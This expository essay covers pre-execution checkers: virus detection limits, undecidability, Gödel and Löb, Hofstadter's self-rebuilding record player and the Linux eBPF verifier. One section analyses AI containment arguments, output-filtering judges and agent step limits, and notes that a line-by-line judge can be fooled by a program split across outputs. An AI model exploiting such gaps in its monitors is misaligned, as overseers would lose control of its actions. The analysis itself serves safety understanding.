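# Machines that inspect an input or their own program before acting

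## How a machine can inspect a program before running it, and what logic rules out

Some machines examine an input, a program from a stranger or their own code before running or acting on it. If they find that trouble is likely, they may refuse to proceed or rebuild themselves first. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined a record player that scans each record and rebuilds itself so that the record cannot shake it to pieces. In a real example, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) checks small programs from users before letting them run inside it. Artificial intelligence theorists have designed agents that replace their own code only after proving that the replacement is better. Engineers building language-model agents now sometimes add a check between the model's proposed action and the software tool that would carry it out.

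All of these machines follow the same loop. They read the input or code, predict what would happen if it ran, and then run it, refuse it, or change themselves first. The part that reads and decides is the checker, also called a verifier, gate or certifier. Most designs also have a fixed part, which directs the inspection or rebuilding but is never inspected or rebuilt itself.

A check that inspects a program before running it can fit in a few lines of code. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Fred Cohen (1984) described a virus V that gives every program it infects the first line 1234567, and a replacement for the computer's run command that reads the first line of a file. If the new command finds 1234567, it prints a warning and exits. Otherwise it runs the file. This stops every copy of V, but Cohen pointed out that an attacker who knows about the command can easily evade it by writing a virus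 V′ whose first line is 123456. In the version that Cohen (1987) printed in *Computer Viruses*, V also inspects the first line of each file it comes across and leaves alone the ones it has already infected.

### Three ways for a checker to fail

A checker is *sound* if it never approves something that lacks the required property. It is *complete* if it never rejects something that has the property, and *total* if it always finishes with an answer. Cohen's run command is unsound as a general virus check, because it approves V′.

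A toy property shows how the three differ. Suppose the requirement is that a program never prints the digit 7, and consider only programs that take no input. A checker that searches the text for the character 7, and approves the program when it finds none, is unsound because it approves a program that prints the sum of 3 and 4. A checker that rejects every program containing a print instruction is incomplete because it rejects a program that prints "hello". A third checker runs the program in a sealed-off copy of the computer, rejects it as soon as a 7 appears, and approves it if it ends without printing one. This checker never gives a wrong answer, but it isn't total, because it never gives any answer for a program that loops forever without printing anything.

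A checker can easily have two of these properties. One that rejects everything is sound and total, one that approves everything is complete and total, and the one that waits as long as necessary is sound and complete. It is harder to determine whether any checker can have all three.

### A machine can hold its own code

Before a machine can inspect its own full program, we have to ask whether it can contain a complete description of itself. Michael Sipser uses a factory to explain the problem in *Recursion Theorem and Logic*, a lecture at MIT. A car factory has to hold the instructions for making cars plus all the robots and tools, so it seems that it must be more complex than a car. By that reasoning, a factory can't make copies of itself. A program that prints its own text has the same problem. It can't store the whole text in a table inside itself, because the program is always longer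 than the table.

The way out is to store part of the text and use it twice. These two lines of Python print themselves exactly:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a string with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with the string itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. (The `\n` produces a line break, and `%%` prints as a single `%`.) No part of the program refers to the whole program, since the second line refers only to the first, and the first is inert text. Sipser calls the two parts the action and the template, and shows that the same method works in plain English. If an instruction begins "Write the following twice, the second time in quotes" and then repeats that phrase in quotes, a reader who follows it will write out the instruction again.

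He also builds a version for a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer with a finite program and an unlimited tape. The machine has two parts, A and B. A writes the description of B on the tape and stops. B reads whatever is on the tape, works out which simple machine would have written it (that machine is A), and joins the two descriptions. A programmer can finish B before knowing anything about A and then derive A from B, so the construction is not circular.

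The recursion theorem, due to the logician Stephen Kleene, turns this trick into a general tool. For any program T that takes two inputs there is a program R such that, for every input w,

R(w) = T(⟨R⟩, w),

where ⟨R⟩ is the complete code of R. In practice this means that "obtain my own code" is a legitimate instruction in any program, even if the programming language has no such command. Sipser compares the theorem to a compiler that adds the command for free.

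John von Neumann had found the same solution for self-reproducing automata around 1950. His machine, the starting point for Taylor's *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, has a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates tapes, and a controller. The tape describes these three components but not itself. The controller has the constructor build the offspring from the tape, then has the copier duplicate the tape as raw text, and attaches the duplicate to the offspring. The machine therefore uses the description once as instructions and once as data, like the string in the Python program.

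From 1974, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Richard Laing proposed machines built as chains of molecule-like parts. In 1977 he described automata that reproduce by self-inspection, in which the machine reads its own body and derives a description from it. Taylor summarises several arguments that copying from a stored description is better for evolution, though he finds the distinction blurred in Tierra, a software world of self-copying programs. If a machine uses a stored description to examine itself before acting, the description will be out of date if someone has altered the machine without updating it. Self-inspection avoids this problem, but the machine has to read itself while it is working.

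Either way, a machine can have its own code in front of it. That doesn't tell it what the code will do.

### The diagonal argument

By Cohen's definition, a program is a virus if it can infect others, which means changing them so that they carry a copy of it, perhaps in altered form. Suppose someone offers a perfect virus detector, D. It takes the code of any program, always returns an answer, and returns "virus" if and only if the program would infect others. Cohen replied with a program he named contradictory-virus (CV), which works as follows.

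1. CV obtains its own code. The recursion theorem guarantees that this is possible.
2. CV runs D on that code.
3. If D returns "not a virus", CV infects another program. If D returns "virus", CV skips the infection and carries on harmlessly.

Suppose a checker D could correctly decide whether any program is a virus. Someone could then write a program, CV, that runs D on itself and spreads only if D returns "not a virus". If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D returns "not a virus", CV spreads, and D is wrong. Therefore no checker can be correct for every program. This kind of proof is called a diagonal argument. It defeats a checker with a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker returns.

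Keeping D secret would stop a real attacker from writing CV, but the theorem would still hold. CV is a specific program whether or not anyone can write it, and D gives the wrong answer about it.

Every detector fails on its own CV in one of three ways, and its designer can choose which. If the detector approves CV, CV infects other programs, so the detector is unsound. If it rejects CV, it has rejected a program that never infects anything, so it is incomplete. If it never returns an answer, CV waits forever and infects nothing, and the detector isn't total. Rejection looks like the obvious choice. It is strictly a false alarm, but CV is full of infection code that lies dormant only because the detector rejected it, and few users would miss the file. Cohen was even willing to accept a detector that flagged many harmless programs and missed some viruses, as long as it caught a large number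 of viruses.

He used the same argument to show that no detector can reliably recognise every rewritten version of a virus it already knows. Suppose D is a perfect test of whether two programs are equivalent, and P1 and P2 are variants of one virus that each call D on the pair. If D returns "equivalent", P1 prints a 1 and P2 prints a 0, so they differ. If D returns "different", neither prints anything, so they behave alike. D is wrong either way, so no perfect test can exist.

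### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Cohen's argument descends from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no program can take an arbitrary program with its input and always answer correctly whether that program will eventually stop. A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if some checker for it is sound, complete and total. The halting proof differs from Cohen's only in the behavior being predicted. A program obtains its own code, runs the supposed halting predictor on it, loops forever if the prediction is "halts", and halts if the prediction is "loops".

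In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on what the program computes, so two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

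The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a solution to the new problem would also solve the old one. It starts with a property that some known program K has and that a program which never outputs anything lacks. (If the silent program has the property, the same argument works for the property's opposite.) Given any program T and input I, we can build a new program that first runs T on I and then behaves exactly like K. If T halts on I, the new program computes what K computes, so it has the property. If T runs forever, the new program never reaches K, so it behaves like the silent program and lacks the property. A perfect checker for the property could therefore determine whether T halts on I, which is impossible to do for every program and input.

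Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, which concern what a program does rather than how it is written. Whether a program has fewer than a hundred instructions is also a non-trivial property, but anyone can check it by counting. Practical checkers rely on this difference by testing a program's text for a feature that guarantees the good behaviour and rejecting any program that lacks it.

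### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

A checker could approve a program only after finding a proof, in some formal system of axioms and rules, that the program behaves. Checking a finished proof is easy. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) gives a procedure of a few lines that rejects a text if any line is neither an axiom nor a consequence of earlier lines, or if the last line is not the statement to be proved. This procedure is sound, complete and total for deciding whether a text is a proof of a given statement. Finding a proof is harder, because a search through all possible texts will eventually reach a proof if one exists but will never end if none does.

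Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) states, roughly, that any consistent system with enough arithmetic and machine-checkable proofs leaves some statement neither provable nor refutable. Sipser derives a version from undecidability. Suppose such a system proves only truths and proves every true statement of the form "program M does not accept input w". Then one could decide whether M accepts w by running M on w and searching for a proof at the same time, since either M accepts or the search finds a proof that it doesn't. But the acceptance question is undecidable, by the same diagonal argument as before. So a system that proves only truths must leave some true statement of this form unproved.

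The second theorem concerns a system's view of itself. Let T be a consistent system of this kind that contains ordinary arithmetic. Write T ⊢ P for "T proves P", and □P for the sentence, inside T's own language, which states that T proves P. Write ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The claim that T is consistent is then ¬□⊥, and Gödel's second theorem is

T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

A consistent system T cannot prove its own consistency, written ¬□⊥. Gödel constructed a sentence G meaning "G is not provable in T" and showed that if T is consistent, T does not prove G. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves that ¬□⊥ implies G. If T proved ¬□⊥, it would therefore prove G, which a consistent T cannot do.

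Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is less famous and more awkward for machines that reason about themselves:

if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

Löb's theorem implies that a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only for those P that it already proves, though one would expect it to prove this for every P. Substituting ⊥ for P gives Gödel's second theorem, and there is also a short derivation of Löb's theorem from Gödel's.

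1. Suppose T ⊢ □P → P. Form a new system T′ by adding the axiom ¬P to T.
2. T′ proves both ¬P and □P → P, so T′ proves ¬□P, the statement that T does not prove P.
3. Adding ¬P to T produces a contradiction exactly when T proves P. This is ordinary proof by contradiction, and T itself can verify it. So the statement that T does not prove P is equivalent to the statement that T′ is consistent, and T′ has therefore proved its own consistency.
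4. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So T′ is inconsistent.
5. Since T together with ¬P leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

A machine runs into a problem when it tries to justify handing over to a successor that reasons in the same system. The natural argument is that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. That premise is a collection of statements of the form □P → P, and the machine can't prove all of them.

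### What the theorems leave open

Undecidability is a claim about all programs at once, and there are several ways to ask for less.

A checker can handle one or a few programs for which someone has found a specific argument. It can also accept only programs written in a restricted language. If every loop must have a fixed limit on its repetitions, for example, every program halts. The Linux kernel's checker for user programs relies on similar restrictions. Cohen's extreme example was a system that can only display files, which cannot infect anything because it cannot modify anything. He thought this might be enough for a mail system, but certainly not for software development.

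Time limits help too. Whether a program ever prints a 7 is undecidable, but a checker can find out whether it prints one within a million steps by running it for that long, though this doesn't show what the program does after that. A checker can also refuse programs when it is unsure, which gives up completeness but keeps the other two properties. This is usually the right choice when running a bad program does much more harm than refusing a good one, provided the checker doesn't refuse so many programs that people switch it off.

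These limits also apply to attackers. Cohen discusses a rogue compiler, described earlier by Ken Thompson. A compiler translates source code into runnable form, and this one inserts a secret way in whenever it recognises that it is compiling the login program. It also recognises new versions of itself and adds the same behaviour to them. The rogue compiler is therefore a checker too, since it has to determine whether the code it is compiling is a disguised version of the login program. Cohen's countermeasure is to write a new login program and a new compiler so different from the originals that the best available software could not recognise them as equivalent in the time it takes to compile them.

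### Does undecidability make a superintelligence uncontainable?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies these theorems to a superintelligent machine, modeled as a program R that takes in the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to its output. Containing the machine would mean blocking R whenever running it on D would harm humans and allowing it otherwise. The proof that no program can do this uses Rice's construction, with a routine named HarmHumans as K. The constructed program runs T on I in isolation and then calls HarmHumans, so it does harm if and only if T halts. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem.

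This is mathematically correct and covers arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any Turing machine, that D includes every input to such a simulation, and that R's language contains an operation that harms humans. I think the argument fails at this step, or at least needs much more support. An interpreter that runs any program and throws the result away can simulate every Turing machine, yet it is harmless on every input. To restore the undecidability, R must also carry out the harmful operation whenever a program it is simulating calls for it. Whether R does so depends on how someone built it, and doesn't follow from its being clever or general. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. The interpreter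 is a problem for that argument too, because its effect on the world is perfectly predictable even though nobody can predict all of its computations.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made a similar objection within weeks of publication. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. It adds that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems we want solved are not arbitrary either. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty cannot be restricted in this way. The two sides therefore disagree about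 how much generality a useful system needs, which is an engineering question that computability theory doesn't settle. CSER concedes that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

Alfonseca and colleagues also correctly conclude that, at best, we must accept a small rate of error in deciding whether a machine is harmful. These errors need not let a harmful machine through, because a checker that is sound and total errs only by refusing harmless machines.

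Their example is the busy beaver, a Turing machine that, among all halting machines with the same number of states, leaves the most symbols on an initially blank tape. No program can identify busy beavers for every number of states. In 2021 the five-state case was still open. The best known machine wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the case with a machine-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, but people were able to settle every five-state machine after decades of work.

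Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary systems and propose building systems for which it is decidable. Builders would start with a finite set of models and operations proven to have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, so every resulting system would have it too. Halting is their main example. One pass through an ordinary neural network is a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always ends. If the input is also fixed at L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and one could in principle run the network on all of them and have a judge function approve or reject each output.

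Checking a halting program on every input of a fixed length is possible only in principle. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2^80 inputs as a tractable number, but a text of eleven characters, at eight bits each, already has 2^88 possible values. They also claim at one point that ensuring that a system halts makes its other properties decidable, which is too strong because the input length must also be fixed. For any program T, let F be the program that, on input n, runs T for n steps and outputs "bad" if T has halted by then and "fine" otherwise. F halts on every input, and it never outputs "bad" if and only if T never halts. A checker that could decide whether F is safe on all inputs would therefore solve the halting problem.

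Their more practical proposal is a filter that runs the model, passes its output to the judge, and sends out a harmless stock answer instead if the judge disapproves. The filter inspects each output rather than predicting the model's behavior, so it works for any model that halts, and no unapproved output can leave the system. This guarantee depends entirely on the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. They also acknowledge that a system that halts is not necessarily aligned.

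A language model that writes until it produces an end marker may never stop, so developers cut it off after a set number of steps. Agents make the problem harder because they wrap the model in a second loop, which feeds each output back in and may run indefinitely. Melo and colleagues suggest either a global step counter for this outer loop or a penalty that grows with running time until it outweighs any reward for continuing. I would trust the counter more, because it stops the agent whatever the agent is doing. A growing penalty works only if the agent acts on its stated objective, which is what is in doubt. Even with a counter, a judge that sees one output at a time can approve every line of a program that it would have rejected if it had seen the whole program.

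## Hofstadter's record players

*Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) is Douglas Hofstadter's book about self-reference in mathematics, music and thought. Its chapters alternate with comic dialogues. In two of these, "Contracrostipunctus" and "Edifying Thoughts of a Tobacco Smoker", a Crab wants a record player that can play anything, and a Tortoise keeps breaking the ones the Crab gets. One of the Crab's players, which he calls Record Player Omega, rebuilds itself.

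### The machines in order

Hofstadter's *Contracrostipunctus* starts with an ordinary record player. A salesman has told the Crab that it can reproduce any sound, and the Crab believes him. The Tortoise finds out the make from the shop, writes to the manufacturer for a description of the design, and works out a set of sounds that would shake the machine apart. He records them as a song called "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player 1" and gives it to the Crab. After a few notes, the player and the record both burst into pieces. The Crab buys a more expensive model, with a promise of double his money back if it fails on any song. The Tortoise destroys that one with "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player 2".

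Achilles, listening to the Tortoise's story, suggests buying a low-fidelity player that can't produce the sounds that would destroy it. The Tortoise agrees that this player would survive, but points out that the Crab wanted one that could reproduce any sound.

After a few more rounds, the Crab finds out how the Tortoise makes his records, designs Omega, and has the manufacturer build it.

1. A television camera scans the grooves of the record.
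2. A small computer works out what sounds the grooves will produce and what those sounds would do to the phonograph in its present configuration.
3. If the phonograph would break, the computer chooses a configuration that the sounds don't threaten. A rebuilding unit then takes apart large parts of the phonograph and puts them together in the new way.
4. Omega plays the record.

Achilles assumes that this ended the Tortoise's tricks. The Tortoise asks him whether he knows Gödel's theorem, and the dialogue ends without revealing what happened to Omega.

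The Crab tells Achilles the rest of the story in "Edifying Thoughts of a Tobacco Smoker". Omega's rebuilding unit couldn't take itself apart, so it stayed the same whichever record was played. After his first attempt failed, the Tortoise brought a record designed to shake that unit. Omega scanned the record and rebuilt itself, but still fell to pieces when it played the record.

The Crab then reads about the tobacco mosaic virus, whose protein coat and strand of genetic material assemble themselves into complete virus particles. This gives him the idea of a self-assembling phonograph, which would have no rebuilding unit for the Tortoise to attack. This machine fails too, and the Crab finally gives up on playing every record. His last player also examines each record in advance, but it rejects any that isn't in the Crab's own style.

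### What the phonographs stand for

In chapter IV of the book, Hofstadter explains that the phonographs stand for formal systems and lists the correspondences. The main ones are below.

| In the story | In logic |
|---|---|
| Record player | System of axioms and rules for arithmetic |
| Low-fidelity player | Weak system |
| High-fidelity player | Strong system |
| Perfect player | Complete system |
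| Design of the player | The axioms and rules |
| Record | String of symbols |
| Record that the player can play | Theorem |
| Sound that the player can't reproduce | True statement that the system can't prove |
| "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player X" | Gödel's sentence for system X |

Both the record and Gödel's sentence G work in two stages. The player turns the grooves into sounds, and the sounds shake the player. G is a statement about whole numbers, but Gödel gave every formula and proof a code number, and with this coding G is true exactly when the system has no proof of G. "Contracrostipunctus" ends with a small version of the same trick. Achilles gives the Tortoise a glass goblet etched with the letters B, A, C and H. In German these are the names of four notes (B flat, A, C and B natural), and when the Tortoise plays them on a violin, the goblet shatters.

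The comparison is weakest at the point where the record player breaks. Trying to prove G doesn't break a formal system. A consistent system never proves G but can go on proving other things, like a player that stays silent on one particular record. The breakage is more like what would happen if the system did prove G. A system T of this kind can verify any particular proof, so if it proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists. But G is equivalent, in T, to the statement that no such proof exists, so T would contradict itself. An inconsistent system proves every statement, which makes it as useless as a broken record player.

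The story also assumes that every accurate player has a sound that would destroy it, which nothing in acoustics guarantees. Gödel proved the corresponding step by showing how to construct G for any system that meets his conditions. A small, sturdy player might reproduce music faithfully for years without ever being loud enough to damage itself. The Tortoise can correctly reply that such a player isn't Perfect, because there are louder sounds it can't reproduce. But then the player's limit is its volume, and the argument no longer needs a record made specially for it.

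### How to break Omega

The dialogues give no formulas, so what follows is a reconstruction of the Tortoise's problem. Let R(r) be the configuration that Omega adopts after scanning record r. To break an ordinary player with a configuration c, the Tortoise needs a record that breaks c. To break Omega, he needs a record r such that

r breaks R(r).

This is harder because changing the record may also change the machine. A record that would break Omega in its current configuration is no use, since Omega will have a different configuration by the time it lowers the needle.

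Breaking Omega may even be impossible. Suppose Omega has only two configurations, A and B. Record a breaks A but not B, record b breaks B but not A, and no other record breaks either. Omega can switch to B when it detects a and to A when it detects b, so no record can break it. Omega can therefore be unbreakable even though every configuration is vulnerable to some record.

The rebuilding unit, F, makes the Tortoise's task easy again, because every configuration R(r) contains it. If a record breaks F however Omega arranges the rest of the machine, then it breaks R(r), and the Tortoise doesn't have to work out what R(r) is or know anything about the computer's program. He only needs to know how F is built and be sure that the sound will reach it with enough force. This is essentially the same problem as breaking Record Player 1. If Omega could put padding around F, the Tortoise would have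 to know more, because the rest of the configuration would then affect how much of the sound got through.

It's less clear why Omega's computer failed to predict this. As Hofstadter describes it, the computer calculates what the sounds will do to the phonograph, and the rebuilding unit changes parts of the phonograph. Perhaps the calculation left out the rebuilding unit, in which case the checker was unsound, because it approved a configuration that the record then destroyed. Or perhaps the calculation included the unit, and the computer found that no configuration was safe. Omega has no instruction for that situation because it is meant to play every record, although refusing this one would have saved it.

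Suppose the Crab had removed the fixed part, for example by installing two rebuilding units that could each rebuild the other. The Tortoise would then need the complete design, including the program, to calculate R(r) for any record r. He could simulate Omega on one record after another. A disc of a given size, cut with limited precision, can hold only finitely many different recordings, so his search would eventually end, but the example with A and B shows that he might not find anything.

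The diagonal argument suggests a more direct method. The record could contain a copy of Omega's calculation, use it to compute what Omega will turn into, and then produce whatever sounds destroy that configuration. By the recursion theorem, a program could do this without circularity, but an ordinary record's grooves are a fixed list of vibrations and can't calculate anything. The method would need a player that carries out instructions stored on the disc, and a disc with enough room for Omega's whole calculation. A smaller record couldn't use this method, though it might still break Omega by luck. Gödel didn't have these difficulties, because formulas of arithmetic can describe any computation and can be as long as necessary.

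Omega would also have trouble predicting what a record will do if the record contains a program. It would have to run the record's program, which would run Omega's calculation, which would run the record's program again. Omega would never play the record unless the Crab had set a time limit on the calculation.

The halting problem doesn't arise with ordinary records, because a record that lasts twenty minutes produces twenty minutes of vibration. If Omega's computer had a good enough model of the whole machine, including F, it could always work out whether a given record would break a given configuration. So in principle its checker could be sound, complete and total. Omega loses because it has a part that it can't change, and even a perfect checker could only have predicted that loss.

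The dialogue gives no mechanism for the self-assembling player's failure. The Tortoise may have attacked the parts themselves. A player that rearranges its parts is still made of the same parts, so a sound that cracks one of them in any arrangement would break the player, even if no unit is in charge of the assembly. This is a guess, and a player whose parts were all sturdy might survive.

### Jumping out of the system

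Chapter XV of the book contains a better logical counterpart to Omega than the table in chapter IV. In the later chapter, Hofstadter considers what happens if someone tries to repair a formal system by adding the sentences it can't prove. His example is Typographical Number Theory (TNT), a formal system for arithmetic that he built for the book.

If TNT proves only true statements, it can't prove its own Gödel sentence G, which is true. Adding G as an axiom gives a new system, TNT+G, which proves G in one line. But G is only about proofs in TNT. The new system has an extra axiom and therefore more proofs, so Gödel's construction gives a new sentence, G′, which is true exactly when TNT+G doesn't prove it. If we add G′, we get G″, and so on.

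Adding the whole infinite list at once doesn't help either, because a mechanical rule generates the list. A program can use the rule to tell whether a formula is one of the new axioms, so arithmetic can still express what it means to be provable in the enlarged system. Gödel's construction then produces another sentence that the enlarged system can't prove. The only way to avoid this is to give up the mechanical rule. For instance, if we took *every* true statement of arithmetic as an axiom, the system would be complete, but no program could recognise its axioms, so no program could check its proofs.

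A system could repair itself in this way whenever someone finds a sentence it can't prove. Like Omega, it would handle any particular threat by changing its own structure. But its rule for adding axioms would stay fixed, and the sentence that defeats it would be based on that rule. Whether an attack on Omega succeeds depends on how sturdy the rebuilding unit is, whereas Gödel's construction works on any rule that a program can follow, provided that the system stays consistent.

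Hofstadter calls it "jumping out of the system" when someone stops following a system's rules and reasons about the system from outside. This is how we can see that G is true even though TNT can't prove it. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a human can do this to any machine, and that minds are therefore not machines. Hofstadter replies that it gets harder each time. After the infinite list of repairs there is another repair, then another infinite list, and to keep track of them we need names for larger and larger infinite ordinals, the numbers that continue counting beyond the finite ones. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene proved that no mechanical method can name all of the ordinals needed. Sooner or later the next step takes a new idea, and at some point a person would be unable to continue, as a program would. Lucas's argument also has a simpler problem, which is that G is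 true only if the system is consistent, and people may not know whether a complicated enough system is.

Whether a program can jump out of its own system depends on what "the system" means. Chapter I of the book describes a program that entered a computer chess tournament in Canada. It was the weakest player there, but it could recognise a hopeless position and resign, while the other programs played on until checkmate. The program could leave the system if that means making chess moves, but not if it means everything its programmers told it to do, because resigning was one of its instructions.

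Chapter XV makes the same point about self-modification. A program can change itself, but only by following its own instructions. Hofstadter claims that the instructions in force at each stage determine the next change. The program doesn't need a part that never changes, because it can overwrite all of its code in stages, including the code that does the overwriting. Omega has a permanent part, so an attacker knows what to aim at. If a program gradually replaces everything, an attacker would have to follow the whole sequence of changes to know what will be there when the attack arrives. Even if all the code changes, the processor that executes it would usually stay the same.

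### Accepting records by style

The Crab's last player checks whether a record is in the Crab's style, while Omega checks whether it is safe. The style check will reject a great deal of harmless music, so it is incomplete. It is sound only if no record in the Crab's style can break the player. The Tortoise could study the Crab's music and try to write something in that style that also contains the destructive sounds. This would be harder than only including the destructive sounds, but it may be possible.

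The Crab's player is a better design than it looks. It plays only records it recognises, so an unfamiliar attack fails by default, whereas Cohen's run command blocked only files with a known mark. The player also keeps the sound quality that Achilles's low-fidelity player would have given up.

Many bacteria do something similar. They attach small chemical labels, called methyl groups, to particular places in their own DNA, and produce enzymes that cut DNA at those places if the labels are missing. When a virus injects its DNA into such a cell, the enzymes usually cut it up. But the label shows only where the DNA was copied, not what it does. If a virus manages to reproduce in the cell, the cell may label the new copies too, and they can then infect other cells of the same kind much more easily. In Hofstadter's story, this would be like the Crab copying one of the Tortoise's records under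 his own label.

In chapter XVI Hofstadter extends his table to biology. A phonograph becomes a cell, a record becomes a strand of DNA, and the broken phonograph becomes a dead cell. The Tortoise's song becomes a strand that means "I Cannot Be Replicated by Cell X". Hofstadter conjectures by analogy, without proof, that for any cell one can design a strand that makes the cell produce proteins which destroy the cell, or the strand itself, before the strand is copied. He also recognizes that such a virus would prevent its own reproduction. Real viruses use the cell to copy themselves before they destroy it. T4, a virus that attacks the bacterium *E. coli*, takes over the cell's machinery to make many new viruses and then bursts the cell. Its DNA therefore means something more like "I *Can* Be Replicated by Cell X".

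### "I Can Be Played on Record Player X"

"Edifying Thoughts of a Tobacco Smoker" closes with a joke about Henkin's theorem and a record called "I Can Be Played on Record Player X". The Tortoise's earlier records, which broke phonographs, usually had the same title with a "not" in it, but the logical counterpart of this new record is harmless.

That counterpart is a Henkin sentence. Halbach and Visser write in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I* that a Gödel sentence is usually described as stating its own unprovability, and a Henkin sentence as stating its own provability. In symbols, T proves G ↔ ¬□G for a Gödel sentence G, and H ↔ □H for a Henkin sentence H.

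In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether H is provable. The answer isn't obvious, because H could be either provable and true or unprovable and false without contradiction. Löb's *Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin* settled the question. Since T proves H ↔ □H, it proves □H → H, and so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

Georg Kreisel pointed out in 1953 that this depends on how the system expresses provability, and Halbach and Visser start from his answer. For example, suppose "provable*" means "provable, and not the statement 0 = 1". If T is consistent, it doesn't prove 0 = 1 anyway, so the same statements are provable and provable*. But T can refute both 0 = 1 and the claim that 0 = 1 is provable*, which the definition rules out. T therefore proves that 0 = 1 is equivalent to "0 = 1 is provable*". In this sense 0 = 1 states its own provability, and it is false. Löb's theorem doesn't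 apply because it requires the provability formula to follow the normal rules, including that T can prove that whenever P and "if P, then Q" are both provable, Q is too.

Löb's theorem has no counterpart for phonographs. Someone could write "I Can Be Played on Record Player X" on the sleeve of a record that smashes Record Player X. If a record with this title does play, it plays because its sounds are harmless, not because of its title. In logic, however, the sentence H is provable because it states its own provability.

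Self-reference can also lead to paradox without the word "not". Let B be the sentence "If B is true, then the moon is made of cheese". Suppose that B is true. Then what it states holds, and since B is true, the moon is made of cheese. This shows that if B is true, the moon is made of cheese. But that is B itself, so B is true, and the moon is made of cheese. Löb remarked that because this kind of paradox doesn't use "not", it can test the consistency of formal systems that have no symbol for negation. In arithmetic we can write a similar sentence with "provable" in place of "true", but the argument then needs the extra premise that if "the moon is made of cheese" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove that premise only if it can already prove that the moon is made of cheese.

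## The Linux eBPF verifier: checking code before the kernel runs it

The Linux kernel restricts which eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) programs it runs, much as the Crab's last phonograph refused any record outside a style it recognized. eBPF is an instruction set for small programs that users load into the kernel. Each program attaches to a hook, a point in the kernel's work such as the arrival of a network packet, and runs whenever the kernel reaches that point. People use eBPF to drop attack traffic, measure performance and enforce security policies. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) dates the system to December 2014 and describes it as of kernel version 6.7.

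Without eBPF, changing how the kernel behaves requires editing its code or writing a module for it. A mistake in either can crash the server, and a new kernel can take weeks or months to reach a large fleet because every machine has to restart. An eBPF program loads into a running kernel, but it runs with the kernel's privileges, so a stray write could crash the whole machine. The same mistake in an ordinary program would usually crash only that program. The kernel therefore inspects the code once, when the user loads it, and then runs it at nearly the speed of its own code.

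The eBPF verifier tries to establish that a program never accesses memory it has no right to, never leaks kernel data to users, releases any memory and locks it takes, and finishes. To prevent deadlocks, in which two programs each hold one lock and wait for the other's, the verifier described by Gbadamosi and colleagues simply forbids a program to hold more than one lock at a time. Programs can call only approved kernel functions, known as helpers, and the approved list depends on the type of program. A policy for a language-model agent may similarly limit which tools the agent can call.

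### From bytecode to running code

An eBPF program is a list of simple instructions for a virtual machine with eleven 64-bit registers and a small stack. The verifier first maps where control can go from each instruction. It rejects a program if some instructions can't be reached, or if one subprogram runs directly into the next. Later kernels accept loops under conditions explained below, although the official documentation still describes this step as banning all loops.

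Next the verifier simulates the program from the first instruction, without real data. At the start, register r1 holds a pointer to the data that the kernel passes in, and r10 points to the stack. The verifier rejects a program that reads any other register before writing to it. It records whether each register holds a plain number or a pointer, and what each pointer points to. Adding two pointers gives a plain number, which the program can't use as an address.

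For each number, the verifier keeps four ranges of possible values, covering the full 64 bits and the lower 32, each read as signed and as unsigned. It also keeps a *tristate number*, or tnum, which marks every bit as 0, 1 or unknown. If a program reads one byte from a packet, the top 56 bits are 0 and the other eight are unknown, so the value lies between 0 and 255. If the program then multiplies that value by 14, the range becomes 0 to 3,570 and the last bit becomes a known 0, because 14 is even.

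The verifier also uses the ranges and the tnum to narrow each other. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a register with the range 2 to 6 and the tnum 01x0, where x is an unknown bit. Only 4 and 6 fit that pattern, so the verifier can raise the lower end of the range to 4.

At a branch, the verifier checks whether its ranges already determine the outcome. If they don't, it follows both sides and narrows the ranges on each. After the test "r2 > 8", for example, r2 is at least 9 on one side and at most 8 on the other.

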